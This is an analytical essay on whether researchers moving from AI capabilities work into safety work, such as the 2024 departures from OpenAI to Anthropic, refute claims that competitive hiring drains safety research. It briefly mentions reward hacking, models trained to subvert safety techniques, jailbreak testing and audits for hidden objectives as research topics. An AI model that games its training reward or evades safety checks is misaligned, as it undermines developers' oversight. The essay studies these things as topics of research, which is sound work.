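# Moves from AI capabilities work into safety work as evidence against a talent drain

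## The claim that hiring drains safety work, and what would count against it

Frontier labs are the few companies that train the most capable general AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They compete for the same researchers, some of whom work on making models more capable while others work on preventing the harm that models could do. The drain claim is that this competition draws people into making models more capable, so less safety work gets done than otherwise would. Doubters point to researchers who went the other way, especially those who left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024 and those who left frontier labs for nonprofits. How strongly these moves count against the claim depends on which version of it someone is defending, and on what the researchers changed besides their employer.

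### Capabilities work and safety work

Capabilities work is research and engineering that mainly aims to make models more able. Much of it goes into pretraining, the first and largest training stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data. Anthropic's advertisement for a *Research Engineer, Pre-training*, as it stood in January 2026, is a fair example. The engineer tries out model designs, compares how efficiently they use computing power, prepares large datasets and spreads training runs over thousands of chips. The advertised base salary was $340,000 to $425,000 a year, plus equity.

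Safety work is research and engineering aimed mainly at preventing harm from models. It includes interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model), tests for dangerous capabilities, safeguards against misuse, and alignment, the attempt to make a model's aims and conduct match what its developers intend. Sample projects in Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, from the same month, include training a model to subvert the company's safety techniques and seeing how well it succeeds, and building tools to test jailbreaks, the prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Base pay for the job was $315,000 to $340,000.

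Both advertisements are for strong engineers, and both list reinforcement learning (training by reward) and the same cluster software as useful experience. So a researcher can move from either job to the other without retraining.

Many jobs don't fit neatly into either capabilities or safety work. Post-training, the later stages that shape how a model behaves and reasons, is the hardest to classify. In a 2023 Fortune interview, *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI*, Dario Amodei described a post-training method called constitutional AI. A second copy of the model checks the model's answers against a list of written principles, and training then pushes the model towards answers that comply. Amodei presented this as a way to make a model easier to control, and said it also helped with a fault of the older method, which could reward a model for giving no answer. The same work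 makes the product safer and more useful, so an engineer who does it could honestly call it either safety or capabilities work.

Another job at Anthropic also serves both safety and capabilities. It involves building systems that researchers use to test scoring rubrics for training, and automated ways to catch reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. Reducing reward hacking makes the model better behaved, and it also means that training produces the skill the developers wanted. Evaluations, which test what a model can do, raise a similar problem. If a test measures whether a model can break into a computer network, one team can treat the result as a warning and another can treat it as a score to improve.

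Safeguards engineering is hard to classify for a more practical reason. MATS Research, which runs a training programme for newcomers to safety research, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. The interviewees described doing safety research and implementing it in products as separate jobs at frontier labs. The implementers have to reduce harmful outputs without making the model worse at coding or following instructions, and labs fill these posts largely from their own engineers. An engineer who moves from a product team to safeguards doesn't change employer or make the news, so public lists of movers will tend to miss the move.

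Team names are also weak evidence of how many people work on safety. In July 2026, OpenAI merged safety and research under one vice president as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*; Chen, 2026, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*). According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* (2026), safety researchers who sit beside the people building a model can catch problems early, while a separate team can act as a counterweight when the safest decision conflicts with a launch. Either way, the merger makes safety staff harder to count from outside.

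### How the drain is supposed to work

The claim starts from competition between labs for researchers. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes rival labs "hiring from the same small pool of researchers". Its latest example was Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, who announced in late July 2026 that she was leaving. Days later she was reported to be rejoining OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better ones. A year earlier, Nolan (2025) found in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* that labs were trying to keep elite researchers with very high pay and strict noncompete terms.

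On the drain account, pay and computing power then rise, and they rise most for capabilities work. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent $380 billion on building AI in 2025 and were expected to spend $650 billion in 2026, according to Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* (2026). Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years. These figures are for the industry and do not show a gap between capabilities and safety work. Job advertisements are more direct evidence of one. A job board's copies from July 2026 give $350,000 to $850,000 for Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pre-training* and $350,000 to $500,000 for its *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*. The top of the pretraining range was 25% above the top of the alignment range in January and 70% above it by July. This fits the drain account, but the evidence comes from one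 company, partly at second hand, and the top of a range may apply to very few people.

Computing power matters because much safety research consists of experiments on large models. OpenAI once pledged 20% of its existing computing resources to a team working on the alignment of AI systems far more intelligent than people (Hetzner, 2024, *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*). A safety researcher who cannot get enough computing time has a reason to change jobs even if the pay is the same.

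Safety staff also leave for capabilities work, or their managers move them to it. Reassigning them doesn't require an offer from a rival. In July 2024, as The Information reported, OpenAI removed Aleksander Mądry as head of Preparedness, its team for tracking catastrophic risks, and reassigned him to work on AI reasoning.

The last step in the claim is that safety work shrinks, or grows more slowly than it would have. The best support for this step is the shortage of experienced people. *How much technical talent is there* (2026), a paper on whether consulting firms could supply more engineers, names access to technical talent as the bottleneck for safety and alignment work. The interviews by MATS Research indicate that the shortage is of senior researchers. Plenty of talented juniors want to enter the field, but each senior person can supervise only a few of them before quality falls. A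 safety team that loses one senior researcher can therefore lose several people's work. By the same reasoning, a senior researcher who moves from capabilities work and can supervise safety research adds several people's work.

This last step is also the weakest part of the argument. High pay and a few departures do not by themselves reduce the total number of people working on safety. Labs may replace those who leave, and the pay attracts newcomers to the industry, some of whom will choose safety.

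### Three versions of the claim

People who argue about the drain often mean different things by it, and the evidence that would refute one version can leave another untouched.

**The one-way claim** is that researchers move only from safety into capabilities. A single person who gave up capabilities work for safety work refutes it. Famous counterexamples are most effective against this version of the claim, which few careful people would defend.

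**The rate claim** is that safety researchers are more likely to switch than capabilities researchers. A list of people who moved can't test this, because a rate also depends on how many people were in each group. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the labs employ 100 safety researchers and 1,000 capabilities researchers, and that in one year 10 people leave safety for capabilities and 20 go the other way. Safety work gains a net 10 people, but the rate claim is still true, because 10% of the safety researchers switched and only 2% of the capabilities researchers did. To refute the claim, someone would have to show that capabilities researchers switch at the same rate or a higher one over the same period. They would need to know how many people were in each group at the start, so the problems with post-training and merged teams apply here too.

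**The shortfall claim** is that less safety work gets done than would get done without competitive hiring. This is the drain claim in the strict sense, and it depends on a comparison with a world nobody can observe. It could be true even if no researcher ever switched, because a graduate who would have gone into alignment might take a pretraining job instead. It could also be true while safety teams grow, if they would have grown faster without that hiring. It could be false in a year with many departures, if replacements and newcomers more than made up for them.

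It would count against the shortfall claim if safety work grew at least as fast in the labs or periods with the most competition for staff as in those with less. People could still dispute this comparison, since a lab with more money may both bid harder for staff and fund more safety research. But it would be far better evidence than any one career. A researcher who moves into safety adds one person's work to the total, perhaps several people's if the researcher is senior, but the move doesn't show what the total would have been without the competition.

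Some of the published worry is narrower still and concerns the loss of safety staff at one company. Hetzner, for example, wrote in May 2024 that departures raised the question of whether OpenAI's safety team was "gradually being hollowed out". *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes a pattern in which safety-minded people leave OpenAI for Anthropic or new ventures, while commercially minded people stay or come back. If that is right, safety research has become concentrated outside the largest lab, but there may be as much of it as before. The paper does identify a real drawback, which is that findings made elsewhere will have little direct effect on OpenAI's models. That would reduce safety researchers' influence over one company's products, but it would not show that less safety work is being done, as the shortfall claim requires.

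### Changing employer and changing role

An employer change is a move from one organisation to another, whatever the person does there. A role change is a move between capabilities work and safety work, with or without a new employer. Mądry's reassignment was a role change inside one company, at least if his work on reasoning aimed mainly at making models more capable. Andrea Vallone changed employers but kept doing safety work when she moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in January 2026. During her three years at OpenAI, she founded a research team on model policy and led work on how models should respond to users in emotional distress. The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team* reported that she joined Anthropic to work on alignment.

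| | Same kind of work | Different kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| **Same employer** | A researcher who stays put | Mądry: OpenAI, from catastrophic-risk work to reasoning |
| **New employer** | Vallone: from OpenAI safety research to Anthropic alignment | A pretraining engineer who leaves one lab for another lab's alignment team |

Only role changes move work directly between capabilities and safety, and only those from capabilities into safety count against the drain claim. "Left OpenAI for Anthropic" places a person in the bottom row of the table but doesn't show which column they belong in. Anthropic recruits for both pretraining and alignment, so someone arriving from OpenAI may have stayed in safety, stayed in capabilities, or switched in either direction. For example, Nolan found engineers leaving OpenAI and DeepMind for Anthropic in 2025, but their roles are unclear.

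The same caution applies to evidence from universities. The essay on Schneier on Security argues that academia faces a brain drain, and cites a 2025 paper in which young, highly cited scholars were especially likely to move to industry. Those moves are changes of employer, and a professor who leaves to join an alignment team is a loss to the university but possibly a gain to safety work.

Three kinds of destination recur in this argument, and some show more clearly than others whether the new job is safety work. A job on an alignment team inside a frontier lab is safety work, although the lab can later reassign the person. A safety-branded lab, such as Anthropic or Safe Superintelligence, presents safety as its purpose while also building advanced models, so a job there may be in safety or capabilities. An independent safety organisation is a nonprofit or public institute that does safety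 work and builds no frontier models. Someone who goes there to do research is almost certainly doing safety work, so the open question is what they did before. The categories can overlap in one move, as when Vallone joined an alignment team at a safety-branded lab.

### The founding of Anthropic

The first large case of the pattern is the departure that created Anthropic. OpenAI (2020) announced on 29 December that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving after nearly five years. The company credited him with helping to build GPT-2 and GPT-3, then its leading language models, and with setting the direction of research with co-founder Ilya Sutskever. He and a handful of colleagues were planning a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research.

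His sister Daniela Amodei recalled in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022) that seven people moved over together at the start of 2021. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) counted the two siblings and at least nine others by June; presumably the rest had followed within months. Anthropic introduced itself in May as "an AI safety and research company" with $124 million from investors led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

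Accounts of the motive differ in emphasis. Waters and Kruppa (2021), in *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism*, traced the split to disagreements over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion. A later profile in Fortune attributed it partly to concern that OpenAI was putting commercial products ahead of safety. In the 2023 interview with Fortune, Dario Amodei said the group believed more strongly than most of their colleagues that models would keep improving with more computing power, and that alignment was also needed because scaling alone would not give a model its values. Daniela Amodei, speaking at Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), described the group as "running towards something versus running away from something".

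It is hard to say whether the founders changed roles. Waters and Kruppa called Dario Amodei a former head of AI safety, while OpenAI's announcement described him as the head of research who had helped build its most powerful models. He may well have been both at different times. Daniela Amodei had been vice president of safety and policy. The earlier work that Anthropic (2021) listed for its team is also mixed. It includes GPT-3 and research on how performance improves with scale, as well as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and research on learning from human preferences.

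The work they moved to was also mixed. Anthropic's stated goal at its launch was research towards "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems". In the interview with the Future of Life Institute, Daniela Amodei described capabilities as the central pillar of the company's research, with a helix of safety research wrapped around it. Dario Amodei compared large models to a computing cluster, infrastructure that the safety research depends on. Even if Anthropic's safety research does depend on pretraining, pretraining is still capabilities work, because it aims to make a model more capable.

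About eleven people changed employers when they left OpenAI to found the company, but an outsider can't clearly tell from that whether they also changed roles. The founding also added another employer competing for AI talent. By June 2025, in Nolan's account, the company was taking top engineers from both OpenAI and DeepMind.

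## Three readings of moves from capabilities into safety

People can cite the founding of Anthropic as evidence for or against the claim that hiring drains safety work, because the company both added safety research and became another employer competing for capabilities staff. They can disagree about the later moves in the same way.

These moves can be read in three main ways. The offset reading is that the market that pulls people into capabilities work also lets safety-minded people leave and helps labs that take safety seriously recruit. The relocation reading is that the moves mostly shift existing safety researchers from one company to another, and may speed up the race between labs. The small-flow reading is that moves in either direction matter little compared with new recruits and labs' own decisions about who works on what. All three are reconstructions. People have argued publicly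 for most of the parts, but no one appears to have published any of the three in full as an answer to the drain claim.

### The moves offset the drain

The offset argument has four premises:

1. Competition for AI researchers makes it easy for a safety-minded researcher to leave one employer for another.
2. Many researchers care about safety, so a lab with a good reputation for it recruits more easily, and a lab that neglects it loses staff.
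3. Some important safety research requires frontier models, so a lab that trains such models and gives priority to safety can do research that outsiders can't.
4. When that lab adopts a safety practice, its rivals tend to copy it.

The conclusion is that competitive hiring gives safety work at least as much as it takes away.

Lazzaro (2024), in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, argued for the second premise in May 2024, just after Jan Leike joined Anthropic. Leike had co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, to which the company had pledged 20% of its computing resources, and resigned saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Until then, Lazzaro wrote, most discussion of how labs compete for researchers had been about pay packages, reportedly as high as $10 million, and access to chips. Because Leike had moved to do "basically the same job"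 for a rival, Lazzaro suggested that a lab's safety record might become an increasingly important factor.

Lazzaro thought Anthropic had been the main beneficiary so far, and gave some reasons for its reputation. The company had polled American adults on the principles a model should follow, trained a small version of Claude on their suggestions, and published research on the inner workings of language models. It had also set up a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and can dismiss directors who fail its mission, although Lazzaro added that nobody knew quite how that would work in practice.

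Lazzaro extended the argument beyond safety researchers, suggesting that engineers who build AI systems might also avoid a company they think reckless, for fear that people will blame them for the harm it does. Government agencies can't match private pay, but they might attract people disillusioned by the industry's pursuit of profit. The point about engineers matters a great deal to the offset reading. A lab that neglects safety may not miss its safety team, but if pretraining engineers care about safety too, the lab could also lose people it can't do without, which gives it a commercial reason to fund safety work. But Lazzaro only raised the possibility that engineers would avoid reckless companies, and gave no example of one who had left for that reason.

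A year later, Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's commitment to safety "appears to have also attracted some top engineers". Besides Leike, it named two former Google researchers, Niki Parmar and Neil Houlsby. But they may have moved for other reasons. Anthropic's latest models had just beaten OpenAI's and Google's on important software engineering tests, which would attract an ambitious engineer just as well.

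Joe Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* provides better evidence. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, where he came to lead a team studying the likely effects and dangers of advanced AI. In November 2025 he left to help design Claude's character and the written principles behind it. He wrote that he felt more comfortable joining Anthropic than some of its competitors, specifically because of its attitudes towards safety. This is direct testimony that a reputation for safety helps a lab recruit. But Carlsmith already worked on AI risk, so his case doesn't show that the reputation draws anyone out of capabilities work.

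Nicholas Carlini has described how easy such moves are. He left a large company that he thought had got in the way of his research, and considered academia, starting a nonprofit, and joining Anthropic. One advantage of Anthropic was that if the job turned out to be terrible, he could leave after two months without making anyone else worse off. He would have wanted to commit to a nonprofit or a university for two or three years, to avoid wasting donors' money or other people's time. This supports the first premise, but only for moves between labs. The same ease of leaving gave him a reason to prefer a lab to an independent organisation.

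### Why Anthropic builds frontier models

The offset reading depends heavily on the third premise, because without it Anthropic's capabilities staff would simply be more people in capabilities work. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) sets out the company's case, which begins with the belief that safety research on frontier models is necessary. It gives four reasons:

- The most serious dangers may arise only in models close to human ability, and researchers may be unable to make progress on them without such models.
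- Some safety methods work only on large models. The company's examples are constitutional AI and debate, in which AI systems argue with one another.
- Researchers want to protect people from future models, so they need to see how safety methods and properties change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, somebody has to produce compelling evidence of it, and the company expects that only large models can provide it.

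These reasons show that safety researchers need access to frontier models, but not that a safety company has to build them. Anthropic argues in a footnote that customer access isn't enough, because interpretability, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and reinforcement learning all require a company to develop its own systems. It adds that the research only helps if an organisation can quickly build the findings into real products.

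On this view, a pretraining team provides part of what safety research needs. *The Checklist*, an essay from inside Anthropic about what success at AI safety will involve, argues that the company's safety research depends largely on access to frontier technology. Too little computing power, a botched pretraining run or a missed change in methods could put that access at risk.

The company admitted in 2023 that this creates a difficult trade-off. Research done for safety might speed up the release of dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers studying models far behind the best ones. As examples of restraint, the company said it generally didn't publish its capabilities research and had delayed releasing the first version of Claude. It trained that model in spring 2022 and used it for safety research, putting off a public release until the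 gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

Those examples are old now. Fortune reported that by May 2025 Anthropic was calling its Opus 4 "the world's best coding model". Carlsmith discusses some evidence that early investors believed the company had committed to staying behind the frontier. He thinks its earlier reluctance was genuine, since it made sacrifices to hold back, but that the reluctance did not last. He would count it against the company if it had made a commitment and then broken it.

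Anthropic's 2023 account also sorts its research into three kinds: capabilities research; "alignment capabilities" research, which develops training methods that make models more helpful, honest and harmless; and "alignment science", which tests whether those methods work and whether models are really aligned. The company acknowledges a long debate over whether one of the training methods, reinforcement learning from human feedback, "really" was safety research, since it also has commercial value. Anthropic thinks it was, because later safety methods built on it. Anthropic would therefore count a move from pretraining into alignment capabilities as a gain for safety, while a sceptic might call the new job product development.

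The fourth premise is that a lab's example raises standards elsewhere. At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, Dario Amodei made this claim about responsible scaling policies, which tie a lab's safeguards to what its models can do. He said the other companies had all followed within a few months of Anthropic, which had "set an example for the ecosystem". He acknowledged that Anthropic sometimes followed the other companies. *Two Anthropics* (Dubach 2026) divides the company's founding thesis into two halves. The first is that powerful AI will arrive whatever safety-minded labs do, so they should be at the frontier when it does. The second is that competition over safety will raise rivals' standards in a "race to the top". Dubach judges that the first has fared better than the second.

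### Objections to the offset reading

The simplest objection is that Leike did the same job before and after his move. If the typical mover is like him, safety work as a whole gained nobody. The penalty for neglecting safety also looks weak in his case. Losing staff hurts a lab only if it wanted to keep them or has to replace them, and OpenAI disbanded the superalignment team after both of its leaders resigned.

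Defenders can answer that a researcher may get more done in the same role at a new employer. Lazzaro recalled that OpenAI never gave the superalignment team the resources it had promised. If Anthropic gave Leike's new team more computing power, the amount of safety work rose even though the number of safety researchers didn't. This answer is reasonable but needs evidence of what the new team received and produced, which a press report of the hire can't provide.

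Another objection concerns Anthropic's argument that it should build models because safety research needs a frontier model. Even if somebody has to train one, it doesn't follow that each additional pretraining engineer helps. A lab with an up-to-date model and, say, a hundred alignment researchers might gain more safety research from another alignment researcher than from another engineer. The argument for the engineer is strong when the lab risks falling so far behind that its researchers can no longer study the dangerous models, but much weaker when the lab already leads. Carlsmith's view that Anthropic no longer holds back makes this objection harder to answer than it was in 2023.

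Other labs adopted similar policies after Anthropic did, but that order of events is poor evidence that Anthropic influenced them. They might have acted because governments were pressing them to, or because they had drawn the same conclusions from the same research. To show that Anthropic caused the change, someone would need evidence of how the other labs made their decisions.

### The moves leave the drain standing or add to it

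The relocation argument also has four premises:

1. Most of the well-known movers already did safety work, so their moves add nobody to it.
2. The lab they leave loses their knowledge and their objections, and findings they make elsewhere have little effect on its models.
3. The safety-branded lab they join puts much of its new talent into stronger models.
4. A stronger competitor speeds up the race, and every lab then bids harder for capabilities staff.

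If the first premise is true, the moves don't offset the drain. The claim that they make it worse also depends on the third and fourth premises, because more capabilities hiring would be what draws more people away from safety.

Gordon Fletcher and Saomai Vu Khan of Salford Business School come closest to holding this reading. Their *Pathways to AGI* maps the moves of about 60 prominent people among some 40 organisations, with OpenAI at the centre of the network. In their account, the founding of Anthropic created a new centre of serious safety research, but Claude's success also "accelerated the competitive product race" that the founders had partly hoped to moderate. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan had done research at OpenAI on how performance improves with scale. That research became the basis of Anthropic's own scaling strategy, so it now supports capabilities work at both companies.

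Fletcher and Khan see a similar pattern after November 2023, when OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive and he returned five days later. In their view, the people who left over the following year were those most closely associated with caution, and they scattered to new and probably competing organisations. They also point out that every lab loses some understanding of its own systems when people leave frequently. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI after two to four years.

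This is useful evidence about leaders but limited evidence about a talent drain. The map covers people in key leadership roles, and the researchers judged for themselves who was safety-minded. They don't count safety staff at any lab before or after a departure. They also don't compare the race with what it would have been without Anthropic, which is necessary to support the fourth premise. OpenAI, Google and others might have raced nearly as hard against one another.

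Andrej Karpathy's move to Anthropic is a prominent example of the third premise. Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) reports that Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, joined Anthropic's pretraining team in May 2026 to help start a group that uses Claude to speed up pretraining research. Axios called the hire another sign that the company was becoming a magnet for respected technical people. One hire can't show how a company divides its staff, but this one does reveal a difficulty for the offset reading. A lab's reputation for safety may also help it recruit for pretraining, in which case some of the people it attracts end up making models more capable.

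Some critics object to joining any frontier lab at all, whatever its reputation. Carlsmith set out their arguments before he answered them, although he was about to start work at one:

- A frontier lab may do more harm than good, because it intensifies the race, brings dangerous systems closer and may eventually deploy one.
- The best hope may be to restrain frontier development everywhere. People can push for that better from outside the labs, which have strong incentives to resist it.
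- Anthropic may already be "sucking up too much of the AI safety community's talent". That could lead to groupthink and make people less willing to criticise the company. It would also keep researchers from places where they would be more useful, and leave the field exposed if one company goes wrong.
- A lab's employees may speak less freely, and their salary and shares may colour their judgement. Carlsmith himself agreed to get approval for anything he publishes about his work at Anthropic.

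Only the complaint about talent bears directly on the drain claim. A lab could make the world safer or more dangerous whether it increases or reduces the amount of safety research. So a person can accept the argument about harm, refuse to work at Anthropic, and still think that hiring doesn't drain safety work. The complaint about talent also differs from the usual picture of a drain, because nonprofits, governments and other labs lose researchers even when every researcher stays in safety work. Carlsmith, for example, studied AI risk from outside the labs and now works at one.

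He agrees with the critics that companies like Anthropic are building a technology with a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. But he argues that frontier labs can do useful things that others can't do as well, or at all. They can study alignment on the best models and publish the results, show what good industry practice looks like, share evidence of danger, and support regulation. He is wary, though, of hoping that Anthropic will do these things when they would badly damage its business. He answers calls for restraint by saying that a pause mainly provides time, which somebody has to use to learn how to make the systems safe.

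Carlsmith also tries the comparison needed to test the drain claim. He feels worse about an imagined AI industry without Anthropic than about the present one. But he adds in a footnote that this comparison requires imagining what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. Some might be strengthening OpenAI's safety team, some might be at nonprofits, and some might not work on AI at all. The result depends on what one assumes they would do, and he gives the concentration of talent at Anthropic as one reason to distrust the exercise.

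A reader who commented on Carlsmith's post thought it read as "a full justification for not working at Anthropic". The reader accused him of ignoring the obvious alternative of working for an international treaty to restrain all the labs. This is partly unfair, because Carlsmith had discussed restraint at length. But he declined to explain what else he might have done with his time, and he mostly accepted the downside of concentrating talent rather than disputing it. His reply to the relocation reading is therefore stronger on the good that safety researchers can do inside a lab than on the loss to the places they leave.

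### Both directions are minor

The small-flow reading has the fewest declared supporters, and its case has to come from scattered facts. One premise is that few people move between capabilities and safety compared with the number who join the labs each year. Another is that the amount of safety work depends mainly on how many newcomers go into it and on how labs divide their staff and computing power. If both are true, a list of famous people who moved in either direction is weak evidence for or against a drain.

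Growth in headcount supports the first premise. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Anthropic have?* (2026) estimates that Anthropic grew from 617 employees in 2023 to 4,747 in June 2026. It also found 954 open job advertisements in 2026, nearly twice as many as the year before. Revelio Labs is a data vendor, and its figures cover every kind of job, so they can't show how many of these people do safety work. But a change of one percentage point in the share of Anthropic's staff doing safety work would involve about 47 people, while Fletcher and Khan's map of the entire industry includes only about 60.

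Managers can also change the amount of safety work without hiring anyone. OpenAI announced the superalignment team, withheld much of the resources it had promised, and closed the team within a year. These decisions may well have affected safety research at the company more than any one resignation did, and the shortage of resources came before the resignations. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it expected its "resource allocation" to adjust rapidly as it learned how hard AI safety is. If the problem looked close to unsolvable, the company said, it might direct its collective efforts towards safety research and halting AI progress in the meantime. A decision like that could move more people into safety work in a month than years of hiring from rivals could.

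Computing power may come to matter more than staff in safety research. Leike said that his new team at Anthropic would work on automated alignment research, among other things, and Carlsmith's list of what a good lab should do includes switching to a great deal of this research at the right time. If AI systems do a growing share of the research, the amount of safety work will depend increasingly on how much computing power a lab gives it, and counts of people who changed jobs would not measure most of that work.

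The best reply is that researchers aren't interchangeable. Fletcher and Khan argue this about the whole industry, where a few people carry knowledge between companies and have sometimes changed the industry's structure. Seven people moved together when Anthropic began, and it grew into a company of thousands. The shortage of senior safety researchers is a smaller example. Senior people also argue with executives over computing power, so some decisions that look like internal allocation may depend on who has stayed.

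Supporters of the drain claim can also fall back on its shortfall version, which doesn't depend on anyone switching, since competition may influence newcomers and managers too. The small-flow reading rules out using a few well-known careers as strong evidence for or against a drain.

### Five factual questions

Some of the disagreement is about values or how dangerous AI is, but much of it depends on five questions that evidence could settle.

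1. What did the movers do before? If many came from pretraining or other capabilities work, then safety work gained people. If nearly all came from safety teams, a defender of the offset reading has to show that they got more done after they moved.

2. What did they do afterwards? The name of the new employer doesn't settle this, and neither does the first job there if the person later changes role.

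3. Do independent safety organisations gain people on balance? If more researchers leave labs for nonprofits and government institutes than go the other way, the complaint that labs absorb too much talent loses much of its force. If more people follow Carlsmith's route, it gains.

4. Did pay or mission move them? The offset reading needs a substantial number of people who will change employers over safety. Dario Amodei has reportedly begun to worry that new hires come for the money, but that rests on one unnamed source, whose remark The Next Web repeated.

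5. What remains after counting both directions, along with replacements and newcomers? A lab that loses five safety researchers and hires eight has more than it started with, though it may have lost experience. If newcomers greatly outnumber movers in both directions, the best test of the drain claim is where the newcomers go, and whether more of them would have chosen safety work if labs had competed less for capabilities staff.

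## The 2024 departures from OpenAI, person by person

The researchers who left OpenAI in 2024 are the usual example against the claim of a talent drain. Whether they are a good example depends on what each of them did before and after leaving.

In August, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) named eight people who had recently left the company: co-founder John Schulman, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Todor Markov, Jonathan Uesato and Jeffrey Wu. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever had resigned in May, and Sutskever later founded his own lab. Goldman didn't report where the eight went, but according to later reports and profiles, at least three of them went to Anthropic, as did Leike.

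### Jan Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner

Leike has worked on safety for most of his career. After his doctorate, he spent six months at the Future of Humanity Institute and then joined DeepMind to do experimental safety research, according to MDWiki's *Jan Leike*. There he built a prototype of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer. He moved to OpenAI in 2021. MATS's *Jan Leike* credits him with developing the company's approach to alignment research and with work on ChatGPT, the alignment of GPT-4, and InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions. He led the superalignment team with Sutskever from June 2023.

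Leike was working on superalignment when he resigned, though some of his other work at OpenAI could be called product development because it contributed to ChatGPT.

Leike resigned over OpenAI's priorities. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman joins rival Anthropic* (2024) reports that he described his disagreements with the company's leaders as having reached a "breaking point". He wanted OpenAI to put much more effort into preparing for its next models, including work on security, monitoring and effects on society. By the end of May he was at Anthropic, where, as Lazzaro reported, he planned to "continue the superalignment mission".

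Leike's new team took on automated alignment research, scalable oversight, and weak-to-strong generalization. Scalable oversight means finding ways to supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for people to check directly. In weak-to-strong generalization, researchers study whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The weaker model stands in for people who may one day supervise models more able than themselves. Leike also listed resistance to jailbreaks on his homepage. He had already published on weak-to-strong generalization at OpenAI, so he brought part of his research agenda with him. He now co-leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, according to his MATS profile.

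Kirchner is a similar case. Four of the nine researchers, Leike, Kirchner, Burns and Wu, co-wrote the OpenAI paper on weak-to-strong generalization, according to ML Anthology's *Leike, Jan*. Kirchner also worked on prover-verifier games, in which one model learns to write solutions that a weaker model can check. Foresight Institute's *Jan Kirchner* describes Kirchner as a former neuroscientist who is now a researcher at Anthropic, focusing on alignment and model safety. Kirchner has more recently studied ways to audit a language model for hidden objectives.

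Both Leike and Kirchner did safety work at OpenAI and continued it at Anthropic. Kirchner helped write the GPT-4 technical report, but that report credits hundreds of people, so his contribution is weak evidence that he had a capabilities job.

### John Schulman

Schulman is the best candidate for a move from capabilities to safety work. He spent nine years at OpenAI and is usually said to have co-led post-training. Data Center Dynamics reported that he led the company's "reinforcement training organization" and was instrumental in developing ChatGPT. But he had also published with Leike and Burda on how to check a model's reasoning, so his work at OpenAI wasn't purely on capabilities.

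In early August 2024, John Schulman announced that he was leaving for Anthropic. He wanted to focus more on alignment and "return to hands-on technical work", and he expected to gain new perspectives among people deeply engaged with the topics that interested him most. He wrote that the decision was personal and that he was "not leaving due to lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI". He said the company's leaders had been very committed to investing in that research.

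None of the other eight is on record saying as clearly as Schulman that they wanted to do more safety work. But the word "deepen" suggests that he thought he was already doing some alignment research at OpenAI. His wish for hands-on work suggests that he was also tired of managing, in which case he was partly moving from management to research.

Schulman's denial fits poorly with the offset reading, which holds that a lab that neglects safety will lose staff. Leike had said three months earlier that OpenAI was neglecting it. Schulman may have been tactful towards colleagues of nine years, or a co-founder may have found it easier to get support than the head of a safety team did. But anyone who says he left because OpenAI neglected safety has to set aside his own explanation.

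Little is public about what Schulman did at Anthropic. ML Anthology lists a paper he wrote with Leike, Ethan Perez, Fabien Roger and others, probably from his time there. His farewell message, which Neowin's *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman leaves Anthropic* reproduced, thanked "Jared, Jan, Dario, and others". If "Jan" was Leike, this also fits with Schulman having worked on alignment.

John Schulman left Anthropic in February 2025. Reuters' *John Schulman leaves AI startup Anthropic* (2025) quoted Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, as sad to see him go but supportive. Mobile World Live reported that Schulman had stayed around six months, while Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati’s startup*, reported five. Schulman wrote that he had enjoyed the research environment but had found another opportunity "extremely compelling".

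Goldman's two unnamed sources said the opportunity was at a start-up founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. The start-up had no announced name or clear product direction, and Goldman couldn't establish why Schulman had left or what he would do there. It became Thinking Machines Lab, which by January 2026 Fortune (2026) described as one of the younger AI labs that compete for researchers with Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Schulman may have gone back to capabilities work, but such a lab can also employ people to work on alignment.

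If he did move from capabilities to safety, even a five-month stay refutes the one-way version of the drain claim. The length of the stay matters a great deal for the shortfall version, because five months is about a seventh of the time someone would give in three years. He probably did less than a seventh of the useful work, since newcomers need time to learn a company's tools and models.

A short stay can also disappear from the net flow, which is moves from capabilities into safety minus moves the other way. Suppose Schulman entered safety work in August 2024 and returned to capabilities work in February 2025. His moves would add one to the net flow for 2024, subtract one for 2025, and cancel out over the two years. Someone who cites his arrival at Anthropic without his departure is counting only the 2024 gain.

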